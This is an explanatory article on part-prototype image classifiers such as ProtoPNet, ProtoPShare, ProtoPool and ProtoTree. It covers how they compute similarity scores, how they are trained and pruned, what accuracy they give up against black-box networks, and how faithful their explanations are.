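# Part-prototype image classifiers: how they work, what accuracy they cost, and whether their explanations hold

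## What part-prototype networks are and what they promise

A part-prototype network classifies an image by comparing patches of it with learned examples of parts. Given a photograph of a small brown bird, it might match one patch to the head of a known sparrow species and another to that species' wing. It scores how well each patch matches, adds up the scores for each species, and predicts the species with the highest total. The scores and the matched parts serve as the explanation of the prediction.

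Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the design in *This Looks Like That*, using the example of a clay-colored sparrow. A person explaining that identification would probably say that the bird's head and wing bars (the pale stripes across the folded wing) look like those of a typical clay-colored sparrow. Radiologists similarly compare a suspected tumour with typical tumour images. Their network, ProtoPNet, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, classifies images by making similar comparisons. In their worked example, the bird's head gets a similarity score of 3.954 against a stored clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 against a Brewer's sparrow's head.

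### Birds and cars

In computer vision, fine-grained recognition means sorting images into the subordinate categories of one broader category, such as species of bird or models of car. Wei, Song and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* that this is hard because the classes differ little from one another, while photographs within a class differ a great deal in pose, scale and rotation. For example, two terns of different species perched the same way can look more alike than two terns of the same species when one is perched and the other is flying.

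All birds have the same parts, so a classifier has to tell species apart by what the head or wing looks like. This suits a network that compares parts, which means that researchers have mostly tested these networks on tasks that favour them. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on such models and found them underexplored outside fine-grained recognition.

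Two datasets dominate the tests. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes a collection of 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 for most species. Paid online workers checked the images, drew a box around each bird, marked the positions of 15 body parts and recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour. ProtoPNet trains on the species labels alone, so researchers can use the part positions afterwards to check whether a supposed head prototype lands on heads. Wah and colleagues warn that some pairs of species, for example among sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers.

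The dataset is usually called CUB-200-2011. Caltech cautions on the dataset's official page that its photographs overlap with those in ImageNet, the large general collection on which most image networks are first trained. A network may therefore have already seen some of the test photographs. The overlap probably distorts a comparison between two networks with the same early training less than it distorts either network's score alone.

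The other standard dataset, Stanford Cars, holds 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. Cars pose a problem that birds do not, because some models look the same from year to year and car websites list cars that differ only in the engine as separate types. The dataset's makers, Krause, Deng and colleagues, explain in *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars* that they merged types whose sample pictures were nearly identical and drew their classes from what remained (197 in this early account, 196 in the version now in use). Both datasets are still current, and Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, tested a new part-prototype network on them along with collections of pets, dogs and flowers.

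### From pixels to parts

A part-prototype network starts with a backbone, a pretrained network that turns the image into features, which are numbers describing its content. ProtoPNet's backbones turn a photograph 224 pixels square into a 7-by-7 grid called the feature map. Each cell of the grid holds a vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. A cell is called a latent patch because it consists of internal numbers rather than pixels. Researchers take each latent patch to represent the region of the photograph at the same position, so a cell in the upper right might stand for a bird's head.

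A prototype is another vector of the same length, which the network learns during training and which stands for a part. ProtoPNet, by Chen and colleagues, also sets each prototype equal to a latent patch from a training photograph, so every prototype can be shown as a piece of a real picture. To classify a new image, the network measures how close each prototype is to every latent patch, uses the best match as that prototype's similarity score, and computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class.

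In few-shot learning, where a classifier must learn a class from a handful of examples, "prototype" often means the average of those examples, which need not resemble any real image. Elhadri and colleagues distinguish prototypes of whole objects from prototypes of parts but, like most people in the field, use "prototype" as shorthand for the latter.

### Where the idea came from

Comparing image patches with a stock of typical patches is older than deep learning. In a "bag of visual words", a program describes small patches of an image by a fixed, hand-designed method called SIFT, assigns each patch to the nearest entry in a vocabulary of typical patches, and classifies the image from the counts. Wah and colleagues tested a classifier of this kind, with colour added, when they released their bird dataset. It classified 17.3% of the birds correctly when they supplied the true positions of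 the parts, and 10.3% when software had to find the parts in uncropped photographs. Guessing would have given 0.5%. Krause and colleagues reached 69.5% on cars with a vocabulary of 4,096 entries and a more refined way of encoding the patches.

Chen and colleagues describe these models as related to ProtoPNet, but note that the earlier models used features fixed in advance and built their vocabulary in a separate step, before a classifier was trained. ProtoPNet can learn its features and prototypes together, so classification errors on bird images during training change both.

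*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), from the same research group, is the closer ancestor. It describes a network that compares a whole image with whole-image prototypes. An encoder compresses the image to a short vector (40 numbers for a handwritten digit), and the network measures the distance from that vector to each of 15 prototypes. A decoder, trained alongside the encoder to rebuild images from their vectors, turns the prototypes into pictures. One extra term in the training objective pulls every prototype towards some training image, and another pulls every training image towards some prototype. When the researchers dropped the first term, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images.

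They also trained similar networks without the prototype layer to see how it affected accuracy. On handwritten digits, the prototype network scored 99.22%, compared with 99.24% and 99.23% for two ordinary networks. On computer-drawn cars, where the task was to name the viewing angle, it scored 93.5%, compared with 94.2% without the layer. The differences are tiny (0.7 points is about one of the 154 car test images), and the tasks were easy. The results show that a prototype layer need not reduce accuracy, but not whether this holds for harder tasks, such as distinguishing 200 species of bird.

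Chen and colleagues report that the method's decoder fails to produce realistic prototype images when trained on photographs. They removed the decoder and made each prototype identical to a patch of a training photograph, so its image does not need to be reconstructed. Using patches instead of whole images also let different parts of a bird match different examples.

### Explanations built in and explanations added later

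The usual alternative is post-hoc explanation, where researchers train a network for accuracy alone and then apply a separate procedure to interpret it. The best-known product is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the photograph to mark the pixels that mattered most to the output. Li and colleagues object that it may be easy to produce several conflicting but convincing explanations of one classification, none of which is the real reason for it.

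Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of both prototype networks, illustrates the complaint in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) with two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence that the picture shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a transverse flute, yet the two look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

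Rudin also argues that any explanation of a black box (a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow) must differ from it somewhere, because an explanation that matched it in every respect would be the model itself, and nobody would need the black box. Even an explanation that reproduced every output could be wrong about how the model reached them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race, and someone who took it for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first model used race.

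A part-prototype network avoids this failure. The similarity scores in its explanation are the same numbers that its last layer adds up to make the prediction, so the explanation doesn't depend on a second model. This is what Rudin means when she writes that the explanations "are the actual computations of the model". Attention-based networks partly share this advantage, because they select regions of the image as part of their own computation. But Chen and colleagues object that these networks can only show which region they used, without an example to compare it with.

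Elhadri and colleagues list three reasons people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final step is a simple linear model, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two hold by construction, but the third depends on what a given network has learned and can be false. The pictures shown to the viewer can also mislead, even when the sum is exactly as displayed. The network compares vectors, which software presents as a highlighted region of the test photograph next to a crop from a training photograph. It has to draw both by enlarging a coarse grid of scores to the size of the picture.

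### The promise about accuracy

Rudin advises using an interpretable model from the start for decisions such as parole and medical diagnosis, where an error can ruin a life. She calls it a "myth" that this necessarily means giving up accuracy. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful features, where she finds little difference in performance between complicated and simple methods. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The large gains came from interpreting the results, which made it possible to find and correct errors in the data.

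Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, interpretable models exist. Finite data are rarely enough to identify one best model, and many different models may score close to the best. She calls this group the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied enough, it probably contains a model that people can understand, though she adds that such a model may be hard to find.

Rudin's argument is weaker for photographs than for tables. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, so an equally accurate interpretable model would have to be a deep network too, and her argument does not guarantee that anyone can train one. Her main support is the prototype networks themselves, which she describes as approximately as accurate as the networks they were derived from. She also claims only that interpretability does not necessarily reduce accuracy. A part-prototype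 network that loses four points of accuracy does not refute that claim, since a better one might exist, but anyone who uses that network would still have to accept the lower accuracy.

The accuracy loss of a part-prototype network is the test accuracy of a matched baseline minus the network's own, in percentage points. It is negative if the prototypes improve accuracy. A matched baseline is the same backbone with an ordinary classification layer, trained on the same data with the same care. Chen and colleagues came close to this standard by training their baselines on the same cropped and augmented bird images as ProtoPNet, and they reported a loss of at most 3.5 points.

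Whether a prototype model appears more accurate than a black box can depend on which black box it is compared with. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) describes a prototype model that tells male from female gazelles with a macro-F1 of 0.878 (a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the classes). That is 12 points above the best black box previously published on those photographs, which scored 0.758, but 1.3 points below an ordinary linear layer on the same features as the prototype model, which scored 0.891. The prototype model uses a newer backbone than the earlier black box, and its improvement over that work evidently came from the backbone.

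Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate the interpretable methods are. Researchers still disagree about what such reports would show for images. Elhadri and colleagues say people are less likely to use part-prototype models than black boxes partly because the models' predictive performance is not competitive, while Carretero and colleagues claim that their model consistently outperforms the plain networks it builds on. The meaning of the explanations is also unsettled because, according to the survey, a similarity score does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced the match.

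To judge such a network, we therefore need to know how much less accurate it is than a matched baseline. We also need to know whether its explanation holds, meaning that the highlighted patch really produced the score and that a person would recognise the resemblance.

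## Building and training a ProtoPNet

### One photograph through the network

Chen and colleagues tried six backbones from three standard families of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). Each was already trained on ImageNet and had its classification layer removed. On top of the backbone they added two small layers that process each cell of the feature map separately and set D, the length of its vector. The second layer ends in a sigmoid function, which maps every number in the vector to a value between 0 and 1. Each of the 49 latent patches in the 7-by-7 grid is therefore a list of D such values.

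Each species has ten prototypes, so a network for 200 bird species has 2,000. The network computes the squared distance d² between every latent patch and every prototype by subtracting one vector from the other, squaring the D differences and adding them up. That makes 98,000 distances per photograph. It turns each one into a similarity score:

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the patch and prototype coincide. The score is then at its maximum, log(1/ε), and it falls towards zero as the distance between them grows.

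Each prototype now has 49 scores, one for each position in the grid, and the network keeps only the largest. A head prototype can therefore score highly wherever the head appears in the image. But the network also discards the position of that score. As a result, part-prototype models cannot count how often a part occurs or capture how the parts relate to one another, which Elhadri and colleagues list among the models' limits.

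Each species' total is a weighted sum of the scores, and the softmax function converts the totals into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between totals, so adding the same amount to every total does not change them.

Chen and colleagues work through a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. They show three prototypes for the correct species and three for a relative, the red-cockaded woodpecker:

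| Species | Prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | Third shown | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-bellied | Total, all prototypes | | | 32.736 |
| Red-cockaded | First shown | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | Second shown | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | Third shown | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
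| Red-cockaded | Total, all prototypes | | | 16.886 |

The red-bellied woodpecker class has the highest score, by 15.85 points. The three prototypes shown contribute 16.929 of its 32.736 points, so almost half the total comes from prototypes that the illustration omits. Explanations that show users only the top few matches should also state what share of the total those matches account for.

The scores can be converted back into distances. No score can exceed log(1/ε), so a score of 6.499 requires ε to be below about 0.0015. If ε is 0.0001, for example, the squared distance is about 0.0014 for the head and about 0.0124 for the wing. A smaller ε would hardly change either figure. If the vectors have 128 numbers, the head patch differs from its prototype by about 0.003 per number, and the wing patch by about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.

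The score therefore falls very steeply as the squared distance rises from zero. The increase of 0.011 from the head's squared distance to the wing's lowers the score by 2.1 points, while the same increase starting from a squared distance of 1 would lower it by less than 0.006 points. Between these extremes, each tenfold cut in squared distance adds roughly two points. A large gap between two scores can thus come from a tiny difference between two sets of features, and a viewer who sees only "6.5" and "4.4" cannot tell whether it did.

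### Learning the features and prototypes

In *ProtoPNet*, the code released with their paper, Chen, Li and colleagues crop both training and test photographs to the box that annotators drew around the bird. The standard procedure therefore relies on someone having already located the bird. They also enlarge the training set with altered copies of its photographs, a step called augmentation. They recommend four NVIDIA Tesla P-100 graphics processors or eight K-80s.

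Training has three stages, and a builder can cycle through them more than once. In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the backbone, the added layers and the prototypes together, while the weights of the last layer stay fixed. Gradient descent is a procedure that repeatedly changes a network's numbers by small amounts in the direction that reduces a chosen loss. Here the loss has three terms:

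loss = CrsEnt + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

CrsEnt is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct species, averaged over the training images. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the other two terms.

The cluster term, Clst, pulls images towards the prototypes of their own species. For each training image, take the smallest squared distance between any of its latent patches and any prototype of the correct species, then average over the images:

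Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min(own-species prototypes p) min(patches z of image i) ‖z − p‖²

The separation term, Sep, does the opposite for all other species. It has a minus sign, so reducing the loss makes the distance larger:

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min(other-species prototypes p) min(patches z of image i) ‖z − p‖²

Li and colleagues' earlier whole-image network already had a term like the first, but the separation term was new with ProtoPNet. Suppose a clay-colored sparrow prototype comes to represent a plain brown back that many sparrows share. Photographs of other sparrow species will then contain patches close to it, and the separation term will push the prototype and those patches apart. Over many images, this favours parts that distinguish one species from the others.

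Because the cluster term takes a minimum, an image needs only one of its species' ten prototypes nearby, and nothing in the loss rewards the other nine for representing different parts. Chen and colleagues show that the three prototypes closest to a photograph of a Florida jay are all wings, and the three closest to a photograph of a cardinal are all heads. They reasonably present these examples as evidence that nearby prototypes share a meaning, but the examples also show that several of a species' ten prototypes can represent one part. This failure, in which several prototypes come to represent the same region or feature, is called prototype collapse.

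During this stage, Chen and colleagues fix the weight between each prototype and its own species at 1, and between each prototype and every other species at −0.5. They argue that this forces the network to learn meaningful features, because a patch too close to another species' prototype lowers the probability of the correct species.

The negative weights do less to shape the features than "This Looks Like That" argues. Let S be the sum of the ten scores belonging to a species and T the sum of all 2,000 scores. The species' total is then S − 0.5(T − S), which equals 1.5S − 0.5T. Since 0.5T is the same for every species, it cancels in the softmax. Weights of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for the rest therefore give the same probabilities as weights of 1.5 and 0. A close match to a rival's prototype would hurt the correct species even without negative weights, because it raises the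 rival's total. The fixed assignment of prototypes to species shapes the features, together with the cluster and separation terms.

Prototypes begin as untrained vectors, so their early errors could disturb a backbone that already produces useful features. Later networks often use a warm-up to reduce this risk. In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) train only the added layers and prototypes for five epochs (passes through the training data), at a learning rate of 0.003, before training the backbone as well.

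### Projection

After gradient descent, a prototype may not match any real latent patch. Projection therefore replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from all the training images of the same species. Chen and colleagues search only the original training photographs, not the altered copies, so each prototype comes from a real photograph. The search takes only about as much computation as an ordinary layer of the network.

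Overwriting the prototypes changes the scores, and could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that sets out when it will not. Take a photograph that the network classifies correctly before projection, and for each prototype let z be the closest latent patch in that photograph. The theorem assumes four things:

- After projection, z is still the closest patch to the prototype.
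- For some number δ between 0 and 1, each prototype of the correct species moves by at most √(1+δ) − 1 times its distance from z, and that distance is at most √(1−δ).
- For the same δ, each prototype of any other species moves by at most θ times its distance from z, less √ε. Here θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every species has the same number of prototypes, m′, with weight 1 for their own species and 0 for the rest.

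Under these assumptions, the correct species' total falls by at most Δ = m′ · log((1+δ)(2−δ)), and no other total rises by more than Δ. If the top two totals were at least 2Δ apart before projection, the prediction stays the same.

The product (1+δ)(2−δ) lies between 2 and 2.25 for every permitted δ. With ten prototypes per species, Δ is therefore between about 6.9 and 8.1, and the required gap between about 13.9 and 16.2. Even at the lower figure, the network must assign the correct species a million times the probability of the runner-up. The woodpecker's lead of 15.85 over its red-cockaded relative would be enough for some values of δ but too small for others. Chen and colleagues say the theorem covers examples that the model predicted "with some confidence", which understates the confidence required.

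The bound is also looser than it needs to be. If no prototype moves, no score can change, yet Δ still allows a change of almost 7 points. A direct argument from the same assumptions gives a tighter bound. Suppose a prototype of the correct species starts at distance d from z. After moving, it is at most √(1+δ) · d away, so its squared distance has grown by a factor of at most 1+δ and its score has fallen by at most log(1+δ). A rival's prototype that starts at distance d ends up no closer than (1−θ) · d, so its score has risen by at most −2 · log(1−θ). With ten prototypes and δ = 0.1, these changes add up to a required gap of about 2 points, compared with 14.7 in the published version. A gap of 2 points corresponds to odds of about seven to one, which is much closer to "some confidence".

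The assumptions about movement are harder to satisfy. At δ = 0.1, each prototype may move by at most about 5% of its distance from z, and for prototypes of other species the limit is at most about 20% for any δ. Because the limits are relative, a prototype that is closer to z may move less. If a patch lies 0.04 from a prototype of its own species, roughly the distance in the woodpecker's head match, that prototype must move by less than 0.02. The assumption fails for the training photograph that supplies the new prototype, because the prototype moves the whole distance to z, although in that case the score can only rise. Chen and colleagues rely on the cluster term to keep the movements small, but the theorem does not prove that training achieves this.

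The theorem assumes weights of 0 where the first stage uses −0.5. This mismatch is harmless because both choices rank the species identically. The negative weights make every gap between totals 1.5 times as large, and the required gap grows by the same factor. The assumption fails in later cycles, when the last layer has learned its own weights.

The theorem is mainly a reason to expect a small loss of accuracy when projection moves the prototypes only slightly. Measuring accuracy on held-out images immediately before and after projection shows the actual loss and takes one extra pass through those images. A large drop means that the prototypes were far from any real patch, and the natural remedy is more training with a stronger cluster term.

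### Adjusting the last layer

In the third stage the features and prototypes stay fixed, and only the weights of the last layer change. A network for 200 species has 400,000 of them, of which 2,000 connect a prototype to its own species. The objective is:

CrsEnt + λ · Σ |weight between a prototype and another species|

The training loss penalises the absolute values of the 398,000 cross-species weights, which pushes them from −0.5 towards zero. The optimisation problem is convex, so it has no false minima to get stuck in. Chen and colleagues report that this stage improves accuracy further.

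ProtoPNet's cross-species weights are meant to be near zero because negative weights let the model classify by elimination, for example calling a bird a Brewer's sparrow because it does not look like a clay-colored sparrow. Such reasoning can be sound, but it does not point to anything in the photograph that resembles a Brewer's sparrow. With 1,990 prototypes of other species, a full account of the negative evidence would also be too long to read.

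Removing the negative evidence need not reduce accuracy, at least at the start, because raising every own-species weight to 1.5 and setting all the others to zero leaves each probability unchanged, as shown above. In the woodpecker example, the displayed weights ended up between 1.046 and 1.180.

ProtoPNet's training objective contains a penalty but does not constrain the final weights to be positive, although Elhadri and colleagues describe them that way. Small negative weights can therefore remain and add up. If a species had 1,990 leftover weights of −0.001 and the corresponding scores averaged 1, these weights would lower its total by about 2 points, roughly what one weak prototype adds. A builder can check for this by adding up the contributions from other species' prototypes on a sample of images. If they are not negligible, an explanation that lists only the species' own ten prototypes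 leaves out part of the calculation.

Chen and colleagues also combine several trained ProtoPNets by adding their totals for each species. The explanation is still a sum of weighted similarities, but with three networks a user has thirty prototypes per species to read instead of ten.

### Drawing the prototypes and removing bad ones

Projection ties each prototype to one cell in the feature map of one training photograph. To find a region of the photograph to display, Chen and colleagues proceed as follows:

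1. Run the training photograph through the finished network and record the prototype's 7-by-7 map of scores.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the photograph, which gives every pixel a value.
3. Find the 95th percentile of these values.
4. Draw the smallest rectangle that encloses all the pixels at or above it, and cut out that piece.

For a test photograph, the enlarged map serves as a heat map, and a box marks the region that matches the prototype best.

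Because the percentile is relative to each map, the rectangle always covers at least 5% of the picture, or about 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels square. That is more than twice the size of the patch that the network compared, which is one grid cell, or 1,024 pixels. For the same reason, the rule would produce a box on a test photograph even if the prototype matched nothing in it, so the box is meaningful only alongside its score. If the high values fall in two separate places, the rectangle stretches to include both and everything between them. The procedure also assumes that a cell's score comes from the pixels at the same position in the photograph, an assumption that later researchers have tested and criticised.

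Some prototypes represent branches, sky or water. Chen and colleagues detect them by looking at the training patches nearest to each prototype. For one prototype, these are all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, they are all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. When the nearest patches come from a mixture of species, the prototype usually represents background, and a program can prune it automatically. The builder has to decide how many of the nearest patches to examine and how many must belong to the prototype's own species. Chen and colleagues' released code requires projection before pruning. Pruning lowers some species' totals but not others, so it makes sense to optimise the last layer again afterwards.

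This test detects prototypes that are not specific to one species, but these do not always show background. It might delete a prototype for a plain grey wing shared by several gulls because its neighbours are mixed, even though it shows a real part. It could also keep a patch of open sea if only one species in the training set appears over open sea. Keeping the sea patch is the more serious error, because such a prototype helps on the test photographs for a reason unrelated to the bird. Elhadri and colleagues report that early part-prototype models tend to learn background prototypes from biases in the dataset, so a person should also look through the surviving prototypes.

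### Settings and repeated runs

Someone training a ProtoPNet has to choose the backbone, the vector length D, the number of prototypes per species, three loss constants, ε, the learning rates, the length of each stage, the number of cycles and the pruning thresholds. In the published reviews of the ProtoPNet paper (NeurIPS, 2019), all three reviewers asked how the number of prototypes per class affects the results or how to choose it. One remarked that people probably look at fewer than ten regions when they identify something. Another asked how the prototypes are initialised and how often projection happens.

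Elhadri and colleagues confirm in their survey that the many settings need careful tuning, and add that training may take longer and be less stable than for a black box. Tuning can affect accuracy enough to confuse comparisons between designs. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) describes a common framework for ProtoPNet and its descendants, with an automated search that gives each version the same amount of computing. The original ProtoPNet reached state-of-the-art accuracy on CUB-200 after systematic tuning and a switch to a similarity measure based on the angle between vectors instead of their distance. The paper concludes that recent gains in accuracy "may be misattributed" to new designs. The result does not separate the effects of these two changes, but it does mean that a ProtoPNet trained with default settings is a poor benchmark for a carefully tuned successor.

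Two training runs with identical settings can produce different prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training and call the resulting inconsistencies between explanations significant. Accuracy, however, hardly varies. In Chen and colleagues' tests on birds, the standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.3 percentage points for every backbone. These findings fit Rudin's idea of a Rashomon set, a set of different models with similar accuracy.

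Variation between training runs does not make any single explanation false, because each network's scores still add up to its own prediction. But if one run identifies a woodpecker by its head and wing and another by its back and tail, a user cannot conclude that either pair of parts defines the species. A builder who wants to present the prototypes as knowledge about birds or tumours should train the network several times and check which parts recur.

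## Choosing how many prototypes to use and how to combine them

A ProtoPNet for birds has 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, and many of them repeat one another. Some repeats come from prototype collapse within a species. Others exist because each prototype belongs to a single species, so the network has a separate copy of any part that several species share. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, give the example of Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow, which each have their own eye prototype. The separation term in the training loss makes this worse by pushing such copies apart, so two prototypes showing the same thing can have very different vectors.

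How many prototypes a user must read depends on the question. Ten prototypes account for most of one species' total, but the prediction depends on that total being higher than 199 others. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, therefore count all 2,000 prototypes as the explanation of a single prediction. This standard is strict, because comparing the top-scoring species with the runner-up takes only 20. Understanding how the network behaves in general, however, does require looking at all 2,000.

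ProtoPNet's pruning step doesn't solve this. Rymarczyk and colleagues found that it could remove at most about 30% of the prototypes, and that around 30% of those it removed showed real parts, not background. Elhadri and colleagues say that people find a small set of prototypes easier to interpret, but that a larger set lets the network learn more meaningful ones. They add that no existing method finds the best number.

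### ProtoPShare: merging prototypes after training

ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes that behave alike. For two prototypes p and q, it defines their similarity as:

similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

Here g(x, p) is the highest score that p gets anywhere in photograph x, and the sum runs over all the training photographs. Two prototypes are alike if they give nearly the same score to every photograph, even if their vectors are far apart. Rymarczyk and colleagues call this measure data-dependent because it compares the prototypes' scores on real images. It can find duplicates whose vectors the separation term has pushed apart.

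Each round of merging removes about 5% of the prototypes. For example, the program might merge a prototype showing the leg of a common yellowthroat with one showing the leg of a prothonotary warbler. It deletes the second and adds its weights to those of the first, so a matching leg now adds points for both species. It then briefly retrains the last layer. In one case, the method merged 18 prototypes from 17 species, all showing a belly brighter than the wings, into one. One species must have supplied two of the 18, so merging can also remove duplicates within a species.

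To test the measure, Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 57 people two pairs of prototypes at a time, one chosen by the data-dependent measure and the other by the distance between vectors. People judged the data-dependent pair more consistent in 195 of 285 answers, chose the other pair in 61, and were undecided in 29. This is good evidence that the measure is better than plain distance. However, the measure ignores where in the photograph each score occurs, so the program could merge a red crown with a red throat if the two always appeared together and scored alike.

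Such a mistake would not necessarily lower accuracy. Even when the researchers merged prototypes at random, the network worked "surprisingly well" with half of them gone. Retraining the last layer can evidently compensate for many bad merges, so a builder needs to look at the merged prototypes as well as the test score.

Rymarczyk and colleagues also adapt ProtoPNet's projection theorem to show that merging similar prototypes leaves confident predictions unchanged. The theorem requires the two vectors to be close together, but the data-dependent measure is meant to find similar prototypes whose vectors are far apart. The permitted distance is also proportional to the gap between a prototype and its nearest training patch, and projection reduces that gap to zero. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about the merges that the measure is meant to find.

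ProtoPShare users still see a weighted sum of similarities, but the example shown for one species may now come from a photograph of another species. Shared prototypes can also show which classes are related. In the car network, the Audi S5 coupé shares four prototypes with the convertible and none with an Acura saloon.

The method typically fails by merging too many prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues found that, for every backbone, accuracy fell sharply at a critical merging step, and they advise monitoring accuracy on a validation set. For birds, they stopped at between 400 and 1,000 prototypes, depending on the backbone. A ProtoPNet trained with 400 prototypes from the start needs no merging, but it was about two points less accurate than one merged down to 400.

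### ProtoPool: learning which classes share a prototype

ProtoPShare needs a full ProtoPNet before it can start merging prototypes. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) instead introduces ProtoPool, a network that learns to share prototypes from the start. For birds, all species share a pool of 202 prototypes. Each species has ten slots, and training assigns one prototype from the pool to each slot.

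Choosing a prototype is an all-or-nothing decision, which gradient descent cannot adjust in small steps. ProtoPool therefore gives each slot 202 probabilities, one per prototype, all starting at about 0.005. The slot's score is the average of all the prototypes' scores, weighted by these probabilities. This makes the assignment differentiable, because a small change in a probability causes a small change in the loss, and training can gradually favour the prototypes that reduce the loss.

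By the end, each slot should hold one prototype, because a blend of 202 cannot be shown as a picture. ProtoPool achieves this with a formula known as Gumbel-Softmax. If qᵢ is the slot's learned preference for prototype i, its share of the slot is:

yᵢ = exp((qᵢ + ηᵢ) / τ) / Σₘ exp((qₘ + ηₘ) / τ)

The ηᵢ are random numbers that vary which prototypes the slot uses during training. Lowering the temperature τ concentrates the slot's weight on one prototype. For example, if two prototypes have q + η values of 0.6 and 0.4, their shares are 55% and 45% at τ = 1, 88% and 12% at τ = 0.1, and practically 100% and 0% at τ = 0.01. Rymarczyk and colleagues lower τ from 1 to 0.001 over 30 epochs. Their implementation divides only q by τ, so the random numbers also have less effect as training proceeds.

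A further loss term penalizes assigning the same prototype to several of a species' slots. For every pair of slots, it adds the cosine similarity of their two lists of probabilities, which is zero only if the lists have no prototype in common. Removing both devices lowered accuracy on cars from 88.9% to 30.8%. Part of this drop may come from rounding at test time, when the network sets every probability above 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0. A slot with no probability above 0.5 would then be empty.

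The published figures leave some doubt about how fully the slots are used. With 196 car models, ten slots per model and 195 prototypes, each prototype should serve about ten models on average if the slots within each model all hold different prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues report an average of only 2.73. Either many slots are empty or hold repeated prototypes, or the average measures something else. A builder can check this by counting the distinct prototypes that each class ends up with.

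#### Focal similarity

ProtoPNet scores a prototype by its best match in the photograph, so a prototype for blue sky can score as highly as one for a striped wing. ProtoPool subtracts the average score over all the cells in the feature map:

focal similarity = highest score − mean score

Focal similarity is a prototype's highest score minus its mean score across the image, so it is larger for parts that stand out from the rest of the image. In one example, a prototype for black and white wing stripes has a highest score of 6.10 and a mean of 0.52, so its focal similarity is 5.58. A sky prototype might also reach 6.10 in its best cell, but if it averaged 5 across the image, its focal similarity would be only 1.10.

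Focal similarity also changes what the network learns from each photograph. When only the highest score is used, only the best-matching cell affects the prototype's training signal. With focal similarity on a 7-by-7 grid, raising the score of any other cell by 1 lowers the result by 1/49. Training can therefore reduce matches elsewhere in the picture while strengthening the best one.

Forty online workers rated how salient the highlighted features were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.66 with focal similarity and 2.85 without it, while accuracy hardly changed. The workers saw a photograph and a heat map, so they could judge whether the highlighted features stood out, but their ratings don't show that those features belong to the bird. A single bright leaf, for example, also occurs in only one place. A second bird of the same species in the photograph raises the mean that focal similarity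 subtracts, which slightly lowers the score for the first bird's head.

The explanation a user sees is again a weighted sum, with at most ten prototypes per class. Sharing prototypes between classes can make their meaning harder to guess. One prototype, which the researchers describe as a convex tailgate, serves nine car models, mostly luxury cars but also the Fiat 500. Rymarczyk and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving at around 200 prototypes, so a user willing to read more prototypes would not gain accuracy from a larger pool alone.

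### ProtoTree: following one path

ProtoTree, by Nauta and colleagues, replaces the sum with a series of yes-or-no decisions. It arranges the prototypes in a binary tree, with one at each node where the path divides. If d is the distance between the node's prototype and the nearest latent patch in the photograph, the probability of going right, which means that the part is present, is:

P(right) = exp(−d)

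The probability of going left is 1 − exp(−d). During training, every photograph goes both ways at every node, weighted by the probability of each, which is called soft routing. A leaf's weight is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Each leaf holds a probability for every species, and the prediction is the weighted average of these over all the leaves.

A single path is much easier to read than an average over hundreds of leaves. Nauta and colleagues tested two ways of choosing one at test time. One picks the leaf with the highest weight, and the other, called greedy, starts at the top and takes the more probable branch at each node. The two can pick different leaves. If the first node gives 0.6 to the right branch and the next node splits that almost evenly, no leaf on the right weighs much more than 0.3, while a leaf on the left may weigh nearly 0.4. In practice the difference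 rarely matters. On test photographs of birds, the highest-weight leaf gave the same answer as soft routing 99.9% of the time, and the greedy path did so 98.7% of the time.

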